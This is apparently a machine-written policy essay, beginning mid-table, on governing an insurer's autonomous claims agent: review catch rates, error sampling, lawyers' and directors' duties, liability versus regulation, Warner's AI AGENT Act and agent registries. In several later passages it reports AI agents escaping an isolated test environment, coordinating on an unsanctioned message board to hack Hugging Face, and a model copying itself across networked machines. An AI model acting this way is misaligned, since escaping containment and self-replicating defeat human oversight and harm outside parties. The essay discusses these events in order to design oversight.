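|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment** | €2.40 | €0.82 | €0.30 |
| **Reduction** | €12.80 | €4.35 | €1.60 |
| **Refusal** | €48.00 | €16.32 | €6.00 |

At a 5% catch rate, even reviewing a refusal saves less than the €8 it costs. Review breaks even at a catch rate of about 6.7% for refusals and 25% for reductions.

The formula leaves out correct refusals that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If that happens to one correct refusal in 500, and each mistake costs the insurer €4,500, the average cost is about €9 per refusal, slightly more than the review costs. With a 13.6% catch rate, the review would then no longer be worth its cost. The insurer should measure both kinds of mistake before relying on the result.

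### Whose losses count

The answer would be very different if the calculation included only the insurer's own gains and losses. Suppose one in five wrongly refused claimants complains and wins. The insurer pays that claimant the €4,500 it owed anyway, plus €1,500 in compensation, and keeps the €4,500 it owed each of the other four. On average, a wrong refusal leaves the insurer €3,300 better off, before the cost of dealing with the complaint. On that basis, reviewing refusals would never be worthwhile, however good the reviewer was.

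So the calculation has to include claimants' losses, whether or not they complain. An insurer's adviser should count the full €4,500, because it is a debt to the claimant, and a client can't treat the money it saves by not paying its debts as a benefit of new software. An economist might count only the €1,500 of further harm, since the insurer gains the €4,500 that the household loses, and that may be the right way to measure the effect on society as a whole. Reviewing a refusal would then save €12 at a 40% catch rate, still more than it costs, but only about €4 at 13.6%.

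### A poor review is no argument for automatic refusals

The formula compares one particular kind of review with no review, so finding that a review saves €6 and costs €8 does not show that the agent should refuse claims alone. Without any review, each refusal carries an expected loss of €120 (2% of €6,000). A reviewer who catches 5% of the errors reduces that to €114. Dropping the review saves the insurer €8 in review costs but leaves the full expected loss of €120.

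The €6,000 is also an average. Most wrongly refused households may lose much less, while one with a newborn and no heating in January could suffer harm that money couldn't repair. And dropping the review wouldn't give the insurer the exception it needs under Article 22.

The insurer should instead redesign the review. A handler could spend nearly 20 minutes, at a cost of €25, reading a file that the agent has assembled, and record a decision before seeing the agent's. If they disagree, a senior colleague decides. Suppose this catches 60% of the errors. For 100 refusals a day, the options compare as follows:

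| Review | Catch rate | Daily cost | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | €0 | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| **Quick approval, tired handler** | 5% | €800 | €11,400 | €12,200 |
| **Quick approval, typical tester** | 13.6% | €800 | €10,368 | €11,168 |
| **Quick approval, good handler** | 40% | €800 | €7,200 | €8,000 |
| **Handler decides first** | 60% | €2,500 | €4,800 | €7,300 |

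The slower review costs three times as much and still comes out best, though it only narrowly beats quick approval by good handlers. The insurer could plant known errors for a month to find out which row describes its own staff. If the slower review caught less than about 21% of errors, it too would cost more than it saved, and the agent should have no part in refusals until the insurer found something better.

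### Step four: limit repeated error

The formula treats errors as unrelated, but an agent that misreads a clause once will keep misreading it. Suppose an update introduces a fault that makes 5% of the 100 daily refusals wrong, and handlers don't notice. The insurer then wrongly refuses five households a day, causing €30,000 of harm daily. The total harm is €900,000 if the insurer finds the fault after 30 days, or €90,000 if it finds it after three.

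Senior staff could re-decide 20 randomly chosen refusals a day without seeing the original answer. Over three days they would check 60 and have about a four in five chance of finding at least two that the fault caused. Two errors in 60 wouldn't stand out from the usual 2%, but two errors about the same clause should, so the reviewers need to record the reason for each error as well as the number of errors.

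At €25 each, these checks cost €500 a day, or €125,000 over 250 working days. Finding the fault on day 3 instead of day 30 prevents €810,000 of harm, so the checks pay for themselves if such a fault occurs more often than about once every six and a half years. Faults that frequent seem very likely in an agent whose developer updates it several times a year.

Insurers can miss problems like this even when no AI is involved. Insurance Age's *FCA urges improvements after uncovering “concerning evidence” of poor claims handling* reports that only 32% of the storm damage claims made to a sample of British firms in 2024 led to a payment. Many of the others may have been invalid, but the FCA found that firms lacked the management information to spot problems in claims handling promptly. An insurer that doesn't know its current refusal rate for each clause won't notice when an agent changes it, so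 it should collect several months of those figures before launch.

Two cheaper measures would also help. The insurer could hold every refusal letter for 24 hours, so that it can withdraw a bad batch before anyone receives it. It could also have the system pause refusals under any clause it starts citing twice as often as usual, until someone has checked them. This will produce false alarms after a storm, but handlers can clear them in an afternoon.

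### Step five: set the conditions

The lawyer can now recommend that the agent request documents and, with the claimant's consent, pay claims in full up to €500. Handlers decide reductions and refusals before they see the agent's view, and senior staff decide whether to report fraud. The permission would depend on seven conditions:

- **Spending limits.** The payment system rejects any payment by the agent above €500 and stops after €100,000 in a day.
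- **Logs.** For each claim, the log records the documents the agent used, the versions of the model and the policy, the decision and the reasons for it, and how long any reviewer had the file open. The insurer keeps the logs for at least as long as a claimant could sue, which for most contract claims in Ireland is six years.
- **A stop control.** A manager on duty can halt the agent within minutes, without calling the developer. Staff practise this twice a year and process a day's claims without the agent.
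- **Sampling.** Senior staff re-decide 20 refusals a day, a sample of reductions and 200 payments a month.
- **Appeal to a person.** Every letter gives the name and number of someone who can change the result and took no part in the original decision. EIOPA thinks an insurer's existing complaints procedure will normally be enough, but a household without heating or water needs an answer within a day or two.
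- **Contract terms.** The developer gives 30 days' notice of any new model and keeps the old one available in the meantime. It lets the insurer audit the agent, and covers losses from faults in the model up to at least €900,000, the cost of the month-long fault.
- **Insurance.** The insurer's own underwriter confirms in writing that its liability policy covers decisions that the agent makes without human approval.

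The developer may refuse to reveal how it trained the model, to protect its trade secrets. EIOPA suggests that insurers make up for such gaps with contract clauses, external audits or their own tests. If the developer refuses those too, the insurer should look for another supplier.

The insurer should also decide in advance what will suspend or end the agent's permission. It would suspend all payments by the agent if one went to an account that belonged to neither the claimant nor their contractor. After two wrong refusals with the same cause, it would suspend refusals under the policy clause involved and reopen the earlier ones. If handlers caught fewer than 30% of planted errors in a month, the insurer would stop showing them the agent's view of refusals while it redesigned the review. If the agent got a new model or tool, the logs failed or the insurer lost its own insurance cover, it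 would suspend whichever actions were affected. The risk committee, not the claims department, would decide when to lift a suspension. The permission would expire after 12 months unless someone made the case for renewing it.

### The lawyer's own duties

Nearly every US state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Irish solicitors have their own rules, but the American ones are a convenient statement of what a client can expect.

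The lawyer first needs to be competent to advise on the agent. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new ethical duties for lawyers, and that the existing duty of competence includes knowing about technology. That guidance mainly concerns lawyers who use AI in their own work, but a lawyer who doesn't know whether the agent can reach the payment system also can't competently advise on what it may pay. The lawyer would probably learn more from watching the agent process 20 claims than from reading the developer's brochure. A competent lawyer also recognises the limits of their expertise, so the parent company's American lawyer should ask an Irish colleague about the GDPR.

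McPeak, in *AI, Ethics, and Augmented Lawyering*, argues that lawyers now need to include AI in their advice to clients. She distinguishes AI that augments a person's decision from AI that automates it. She considers automation riskier for people's rights, but accepts that people may rely too heavily on AI even when they make the final decision. A lawyer should therefore be careful with this distinction, because if handlers approve nearly every refusal the agent proposes, calling their decisions "augmented" will reassure the client without protecting claimants.

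McPeak also observes that suppliers use contracts to shift liability to their users, and that Tesla has escaped liability in some cases because its manual makes drivers responsible for monitoring the car. The lawyer should therefore read the agent's manual as well as the contract. If the manual tells customers to check every output, the developer could argue that the insurer broke the terms by letting the agent pay claims on its own, and refuse to cover the loss.

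Candour is harder when the law is unsettled, so the lawyer should tell the client which points are settled, which are probable and which are open. It is settled that the insurer must pay a valid claim even if the AI agent refused it. A regulator would probably treat a six-minute approval that almost never changes the result as no human decision. It is still open who bears an unforeseen loss when every company took care. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) reports that IMDA's working group left that question for further study.

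ABA Model Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. It also lets a lawyer refer to "moral, economic, social and political factors" as well as law, but doesn't require this in every case. American Inns of Court's *The Lawyer as Advisor on “Other Considerations”* quotes a commentary under which a lawyer must sometimes go beyond narrow legal advice to take proper care of a client. Here the lawyer should tell the claims director that part of the project's expected saving would come from people who are owed money and don't complain. That is uncomfortable to tell a paying client, but the official comment on the rule, which Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-502.1. Advisor* reproduces, notes that legal advice often involves "unpleasant facts" that a client would prefer not to confront.

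### The directors' duty of oversight

According to Mondaq's summary of Delaware law, the parent company's directors have their own duty to make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for reporting significant risks, and then to pay attention to what it reports. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. A shareholder who sues for breach has to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness.

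The duty still matters because a company can't waive it. Many Delaware companies have charters that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that this protection doesn't cover breaches of the duty of loyalty, which includes oversight under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about a fatal listeria outbreak at an ice cream company, Delaware's Supreme Court expected the board itself to oversee a risk critical to the business. Paying valid claims is what an insurer sells, so its board would be unwise to assume that wrongly refusing them is a less important risk than contamination was for the ice cream company.

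No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). The best recent guide is a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors and officers, which the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed in August 2026. A door plug had blown out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX over Portland in January 2024 because workers removed its bolts during a repair and did not put them back. The shareholders pointed to dozens of alleged warnings in reports to the board. The court saw those reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). The board had even agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety.

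The court also distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh, from clear legal obligations, which they must obey. The choice between an €8 review and a €25 review is a business judgment for the insurer's parent, and its directors are unlikely to be liable if they choose badly after a real discussion. Their position would be much weaker if their lawyer had told them that the subsidiary's automatic refusals were unlawful and they let the refusals continue because the project was saving money.

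Boeing won, but in September 2025 the same court let oversight claims in a case about the drug company Teligent go ahead, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Directors may also find AI harder to oversee than aircraft repairs because, as Bongiorno and colleagues point out, it can be difficult to understand why a model behaves as it does. But directors can ask for useful figures without understanding the model. A two-page quarterly report could give the number of decisions the agent made alone, the error rates in the samples, the share of planted errors that handlers caught, complaints under each clause and every suspension. EIOPA expects the Irish subsidiary's own directors to know how the company uses AI and what could go wrong, so they should receive the same report.

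### Leaving the choice of risk to the client

Under ABA Model Rule 1.2(a), the client decides what it wants to achieve, and the lawyer consults the client about how to achieve it. Lawyers shouldn't let their own views of AI distort their advice, either by presenting a cautious preference as a legal requirement or by leaving out the harm that remains.

The insurer has at least three lawful options. It could use the agent only to prepare files, which is safest but would do the least to shorten the nine-day wait. It could adopt the arrangement in step five. Or it could adopt that arrangement and also let the agent refuse claims on a few factual grounds, such as a policy that ended before the damage, if Irish counsel was satisfied that an exception under Article 22 applied. The lawyer should recommend one and say why, but a board that understands the figures may reasonably choose another. A small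 insurer that couldn't survive a €900,000 mistake has good reason to be more cautious than a large one.

The client's freedom to choose has two limits. First, the lawyer's client is the company, not the claims director. If the director insists on automatic refusals that the lawyer believes are unlawful, and the company could suffer serious harm, the lawyer should take the matter to the general counsel and, if necessary, to the board. Second, much of the risk falls on people the lawyer doesn't represent. Although the insurer can accept a €300 loss of its own, it can't accept a month without heating on a claimant's behalf. The advice should therefore show separately the harm each option is likely to cause the insurer, its customers and third parties such as the neighbour with the collapsed ceiling.

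### What the file should record

EIOPA's Opinion includes an expert group's list of records that an insurer might keep for its riskier AI systems. These include the insurer's reasons for using AI and for choosing this system over others, who is responsible for what, how it measures performance and what level it considers good enough, how it protects the system from manipulation, and how it expects the system to affect customers. EIOPA offers the list as an example, not a requirement.

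The file should also explain the decision to grant autonomy. For each of the five actions, it should record what the agent may do alone, the legal basis for that, and the error rate, catch rate and loss the insurer assumed. Each figure needs a source, even if it is "claims director's estimate". The file should list the options the board rejected and any objections. It should also set out the seven conditions, the events that end the permission, who can stop the agent, and when the permission expires. If the insurer later departs from a condition, it should record the reason at the time.

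The insurer should keep the legal advice apart from these operating records. Courts often let a client keep its lawyer's advice confidential, but the insurer will want to show a regulator its samples and settings, which is harder if they are mixed with the advice. Shareholders of a Delaware company can also obtain some of its internal records before they sue, and often do in oversight cases, so directors should assume that an opponent will one day read their minutes.

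The most useful entries are specific. "The board discussed AI risk and was satisfied with the controls" would be little help. A better entry would read, "In a four-week test, handlers who approved refusals in six minutes caught 14% of planted errors, and handlers who decided first caught 60%. The board chose the second method at €25 per refusal. It expects about €4,800 of harm a day to remain, mostly to claimants, and will review the decision in June."

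## Writing the rules: what policymakers must decide

The insurer's board chose the €25 review knowing that about €4,800 of harm a day would remain, mostly to claimants. That was sensible given the insurer's own figures. A legislature could reasonably choose differently with the same figures, because it decides for every insurer at once and has to consider people whom no insurer represents.

### What one client's decision leaves out

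Some of those people have no connection with the company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face's live systems. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing such capable models without adequate safeguards. A court may eventually make OpenAI pay, but a company planning a test has little reason to consider an outsider's losses unless it expects to pay for them.

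A careful insurer can also lose out to its competitors. With 100 refusals a day, the €25 review costs about €625,000 over a year of 250 working days and prevents 300 of the 500 wrong refusals. On the earlier estimate, each wrong refusal leaves an insurer €3,300 better off. A rival that dropped the review would save the €625,000 and gain almost another €1 million from the extra households it wrongly refused. It could use the money to cut premiums, and customers comparing prices would not know why it was cheaper. Insurers might all prefer a market in which every insurer reviewed refusals properly, but none can create that market alone.

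A fault in a shared model does damage at every firm that uses it. The month-long fault that did €900,000 of harm at one insurer would do €18 million in total across twenty insurers of the same size.

A large insurer can insist that its AI developer give notice of new models, allow audits and cover losses, while a small insurer will probably have to sign the standard contract. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) observes that unequal bargaining power often leaves deployers with an unfair share of the legal burden. A statute can require the same minimum terms in every contract.

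An insurer that dismisses its claims handlers may assume that it could hire others if its AI agent failed. That is true for the first insurer to automate, but if they all do it, in a few years hardly any experienced handlers will be left to hire, even though no company chose that result.

These effects don't all favour stricter rules. When one insurer runs a careful trial and publishes the results, its rivals learn from it for free, so companies probably run fewer trials than would be good for everyone. A legislature might sensibly pay for a trial that a cautious board would turn down.

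### Liability or rules in advance

A legislature can set rules before anyone gets hurt, or make whoever causes harm pay afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company that causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when companies know more than officials, because it lets the companies choose their precautions, but it works badly when they can't pay or nobody sues. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) points out that liability is often cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors usually check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed.

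In Davis Wright Tremaine's example, a user asks a travel-booking agent for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than they expected. The user knows better than any official what they meant, and will notice the mistake when the bill arrives. The company behind the agent can easily afford a hotel bill. Inspecting these agents would be poor value. If 2,000 companies ran them and each inspection cost €5,000, a yearly check would cost €10 million, enough to give 50,000 people €200 back. But hardly anyone sues over €200, and Shavell shows that when a loss is smaller than the cost of suing, a company may skip even a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss. Travellers therefore need a quick way to get a refund, like the procedure for disputing a card payment, more than they need a regulator to approve the agent.

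An agent that refuses insurance claims is a harder case. The insurer understands its claims much better than a regulator, and it can usually pay damages because regulators make insurers hold capital. But a household that doesn't realise its claim was wrongly refused won't sue. Shavell finds liability most useful when victims naturally see how the harm came about, and regulation more useful when the state must work to find out. The legislature should keep liability and add a duty to look for errors. Supervisors already inspect insurers, so the extra cost should be modest.

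Liability is weakest for an agent that operates a power grid. A long blackout could cost billions, more than the operator is worth, and most victims would each lose too little to sue. The operator knows its own equipment best, but officials may know more about how a failure would spread to neighbouring networks. Because there are few operators, examining each one would also cost little compared with a blackout. The legislature should require a licence before such an agent is deployed. Blycha and colleagues report that companies including Hitachi Energy, NextEra Energy and Siemens Energy are working with NVIDIA's agent safety tools, which confine each agent to an isolated environment. A regulator will need those companies' knowledge to write a good licence test, but it should not let them write it alone.

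Legislatures can also combine regulation with liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators know too little about each company's risk, and that companies escape some lawsuits and can't always pay damages. Under those assumptions, using both is generally better than relying on either. A rule can set a minimum that suits an ordinary insurer, and liability can give an insurer with unusually vulnerable customers a reason to do more. This works only if following the rule is not a complete defence in court, because otherwise that insurer would do only the minimum.

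### What each instrument needs

| Instrument | What it needs in order to work | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | A definition that companies can't design around, and a way to detect breaches | Harm that no payment could repair |
| **Mandatory human approval** | Reviewers with time and skill, and someone who measures how many errors they catch | Rare, serious decisions, such as accusations of fraud |
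| **Licence** | A test that predicts behaviour in use, expert staff, and a regulator willing to withdraw it | A few operators that could cause enormous losses |
| **Compulsory insurance** | Underwriters who can price the risk and see the precautions | Companies that couldn't pay for a large loss themselves |
| **Incident reporting** | Protection for people who report, and someone who warns other users | Many companies relying on one model |
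| **Agent identification** | A trusted registry, and businesses that turn unidentified agents away | Agents that deal with strangers |
| **Supervised trial** | A limit on the harm, regulators who watch closely, and published results | New uses with no track record |
| **Law that expires unless renewed** | Evidence before the deadline, and a plan in case the law lapses | Rules that new models may soon make obsolete |

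Mandatory approval is probably the most tempting of these because a legislator can write it in one sentence and everyone understands it, but it is also the easiest to satisfy without careful review. If a statute required only "review by a qualified person", a handler who catches 5% of errors would meet the requirement as fully as one who catches 60%. The statute would help claimants more if it required companies to plant known errors, report how many their reviewers catch, and redesign the review when they catch too few.

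Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it, and some have begun to exclude AI from their policies. If nobody sells the cover, requiring it amounts to banning the activity. A legislature that wants the activity to continue would have to offer public cover for the largest losses or start by requiring only a small amount of insurance.

Incident reporting can fail because companies fear the consequences. American pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a voluntary system for AI incidents modelled on aviation's (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). The European Commission relies more on compulsion. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them (Jahangir,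 *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). Compulsion is better for uncovering incidents a company would like to hide, while confidential reporting is better for near misses, which an outsider would not know to ask about.

An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law but doesn't ensure they review it carefully. Congress kept extending temporary surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 until some of them lapsed in 2020. An AI statute should require a regulator to publish error rates and costs at least six months before the renewal vote.

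### The AI AGENT Act

Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate much about AI agents without settling how autonomous they may be. Its main aim is competition, and large platforms would have to let customers use AI agents of their choice. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who could send her own agent to shop there. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa served her interests.

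*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), the text Warner published in June, covers agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform, meaning one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The platforms include shops, social media and personal finance services, and the office's summary also mentions travel booking (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). The bill doesn't cover a household insurer's claims agent, because that agent works for the insurer, but a hobbyist who runs an agent for their own shopping would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

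The agent must protect the user's data and not use it for advertising. It may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of a prudent person, keep real-time records of what it does, and get express permission before passing its authority to another agent. No contract or consent form can waive these duties. This would prevent an agent's provider from making its customers responsible for everything in the small print, as Company Y tried to do with Alice.

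Companies that provide agents would also register with the FTC, which could remove them for breaches. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Independent bodies could certify agents, and certified agents would be presumed to comply. The draft excludes any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. That is a weak safeguard, because a certifier that got a third of its revenue from each of three providers would still qualify.

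The draft never specifies which actions need human approval. An agent's authority must be "scope-limited" and revocable, but a user could make the scope very wide. The FTC may define the permitted scope in particular commercial settings, so it would decide how much autonomy a shopping or banking agent gets. Goodman warns that the FTC has become less independent since *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners.

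Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't determine when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an authenticated agent acts without authority. If the New York hotel costs $900 a night, the FTC might pursue a careless provider, but the bill doesn't establish whether the hotel must refund the money. The bill assumes that agents will enter a platform through a separate, official interface, and doesn't deal with agents that control the user's own browser. Under the draft, a group of federal agencies would propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake", but only harm to businesses and the government, not to ordinary people who never hired the agent.

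Goodman's main objection is that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of what an agent did and why. This matters less than it may seem, because the draft asks only for records of actions, which ordinary software can log. Proving disloyalty is harder, but an investigator could test for it without knowing the agent's reasoning. They could give the agent the same request a thousand times, with and without a hidden commission from one seller, and count how often its choice changed. Goodman also observes that a consumer protection law can't address what people lose when they stop making choices for themselves, which they lose even if the agent is perfectly loyal.

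Warner's AI AGENT Act looks unlikely to pass quickly. He introduced it on 21 July, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It was still there in the latest reports, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, has since published her own principles, which give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Around the same time, a single Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill of Warner's (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing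 AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

The bill concentrates on uses like travel booking, where the case for advance approval is weakest under Shavell's tests. FTC enforcement would still help with losses too small to sue over. Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of the most advanced models before release, is more relevant to the Hugging Face attack.

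### Tying every agent to a responsible person

Blycha and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme in November 2026. An independent registry would link each agent to a legal person, meaning an individual or an organisation, and to a machine-readable statement of what the agent may do. Before each significant action, each party's software would check the action against that statement, then allow it, block it or refer it to a human.

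Suppose the insurer registers its claims agent with authority to pay up to €500, and the agent tries to send a builder €5,000. The insurer's software would stop the payment or refer it to a named manager. If the insurer had withdrawn the agent's authority an hour earlier, the builder's bank could see that in the registry and refuse to deal with the agent. A payment cap would already give the insurer most of this protection. The registry would mainly add a way for strangers to check the agent's authority themselves. The EU's existing database of high-risk AI systems lists systems and their providers but doesn't check what the systems do.

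*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that for registration to work, agents must carry credentials and businesses must check them, much as banks check the identity of new customers. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. Without a duty to check, mostly people with nothing to hide would register their agents.

The obvious objection to registration is that it can be evaded. Blycha and colleagues accept that a determined operator can stay outside the system, and that how much it reduces harm depends on how many agents are inside it. Under the proposal in *How to Count AIs*, people acting for themselves would face no new checks, so an unregistered agent could use a browser and pretend to be a person. Some agents may have no owner to register them. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight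 machines on a small network in four of five trials, although the testers had made the machines trivially easy to break into.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that identification may do little to prevent a break-in. The agents exploited security flaws instead of using an official interface, so a credential check there would not have stopped them. OpenAI admitted its agents' involvement five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and a registry might have shortened that delay.

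Recording who approved an action doesn't ensure that the person thought about it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would attribute a careless approval to the person who gave it but would not prevent it. Given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved, the registry could make it easy to blame tired people for careless approvals. It should name the organisation as responsible, not the employee who gave the approval.

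Finding the responsible person also doesn't help a victim if that person has no money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who never reach court from those who can't pay. Registration makes it harder for defendants to disappear, but a company with €1,000 in the bank can register an agent as easily as an insurer can. To address this, a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, proposes adding proof of financial responsibility and a power of suspension to registration, as the law already does for aircraft, ships and lorries. Harm to outsiders would still raise unsettled questions, because the contracts in Blycha and colleagues' scheme bind only the parties to them.

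The scheme is also untested, and it relies on protocols that one company, Nooriam, developed and currently maintains. A government could start with only the agents that move money or control infrastructure. Banks and grid operators already check whom they deal with, and they could refuse unregistered agents without every website having to do the same.

### A rule for every household insurer

If an industry rule made insurers pool the results of their checks, they could find faults that none of them would find quickly alone. Suppose one in 200 of a new model's refusals is wrong for the same reason. An insurer that re-decides 20 refusals a day would need nearly eight working weeks to have a 90% chance of seeing that error twice. Twenty insurers using the same model would together check 400 refusals a day and have the same chance within two days. They would have to record errors in the same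 format, by policy clause and model version, and the regulator would have to warn all twenty as soon as a pattern appeared. The pool would also help small insurers, which refuse too few claims to learn much from their own samples.

The legislature could set a minimum share of mistaken refusals that every insurer must catch, and let each insurer choose how to do so. Careful insurers would then no longer lose customers to competitors that save money by dropping review. The rule should not require handlers to quickly approve every refusal, because this costs more than it saves if tired handlers catch only 5% of the errors.

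Some protections have to come from a statute because no contract would supply them. A statute could give the neighbour with the collapsed ceiling a right to an explanation and to a decision by a person, even though she bought nothing from the insurer. It could also make the insurer liable to her for the agent's mistake as if an employee had made it. Small insurers could get notice of model changes and a right to audit without having to bargain for them.

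The regulator must also be able to suspend a faulty model. If it did so in the week after a storm, twenty insurers would need people to decide claims at the same time, and they couldn't borrow one another's staff. Each insurer should therefore have handlers decide perhaps a tenth of its claims in normal times. Those handlers couldn't clear the whole backlog, but they could decide the claims for homes without heating or water.

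Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right share, or what catch rate handlers can sustain for years. The rule could expire after three years unless the legislature renewed it, with the pooled error rates published well before the vote. If the agents refused fewer valid claims than the handlers, the legislature could loosen the rule, but it should keep the right of appeal and enough trained people to take the work back.
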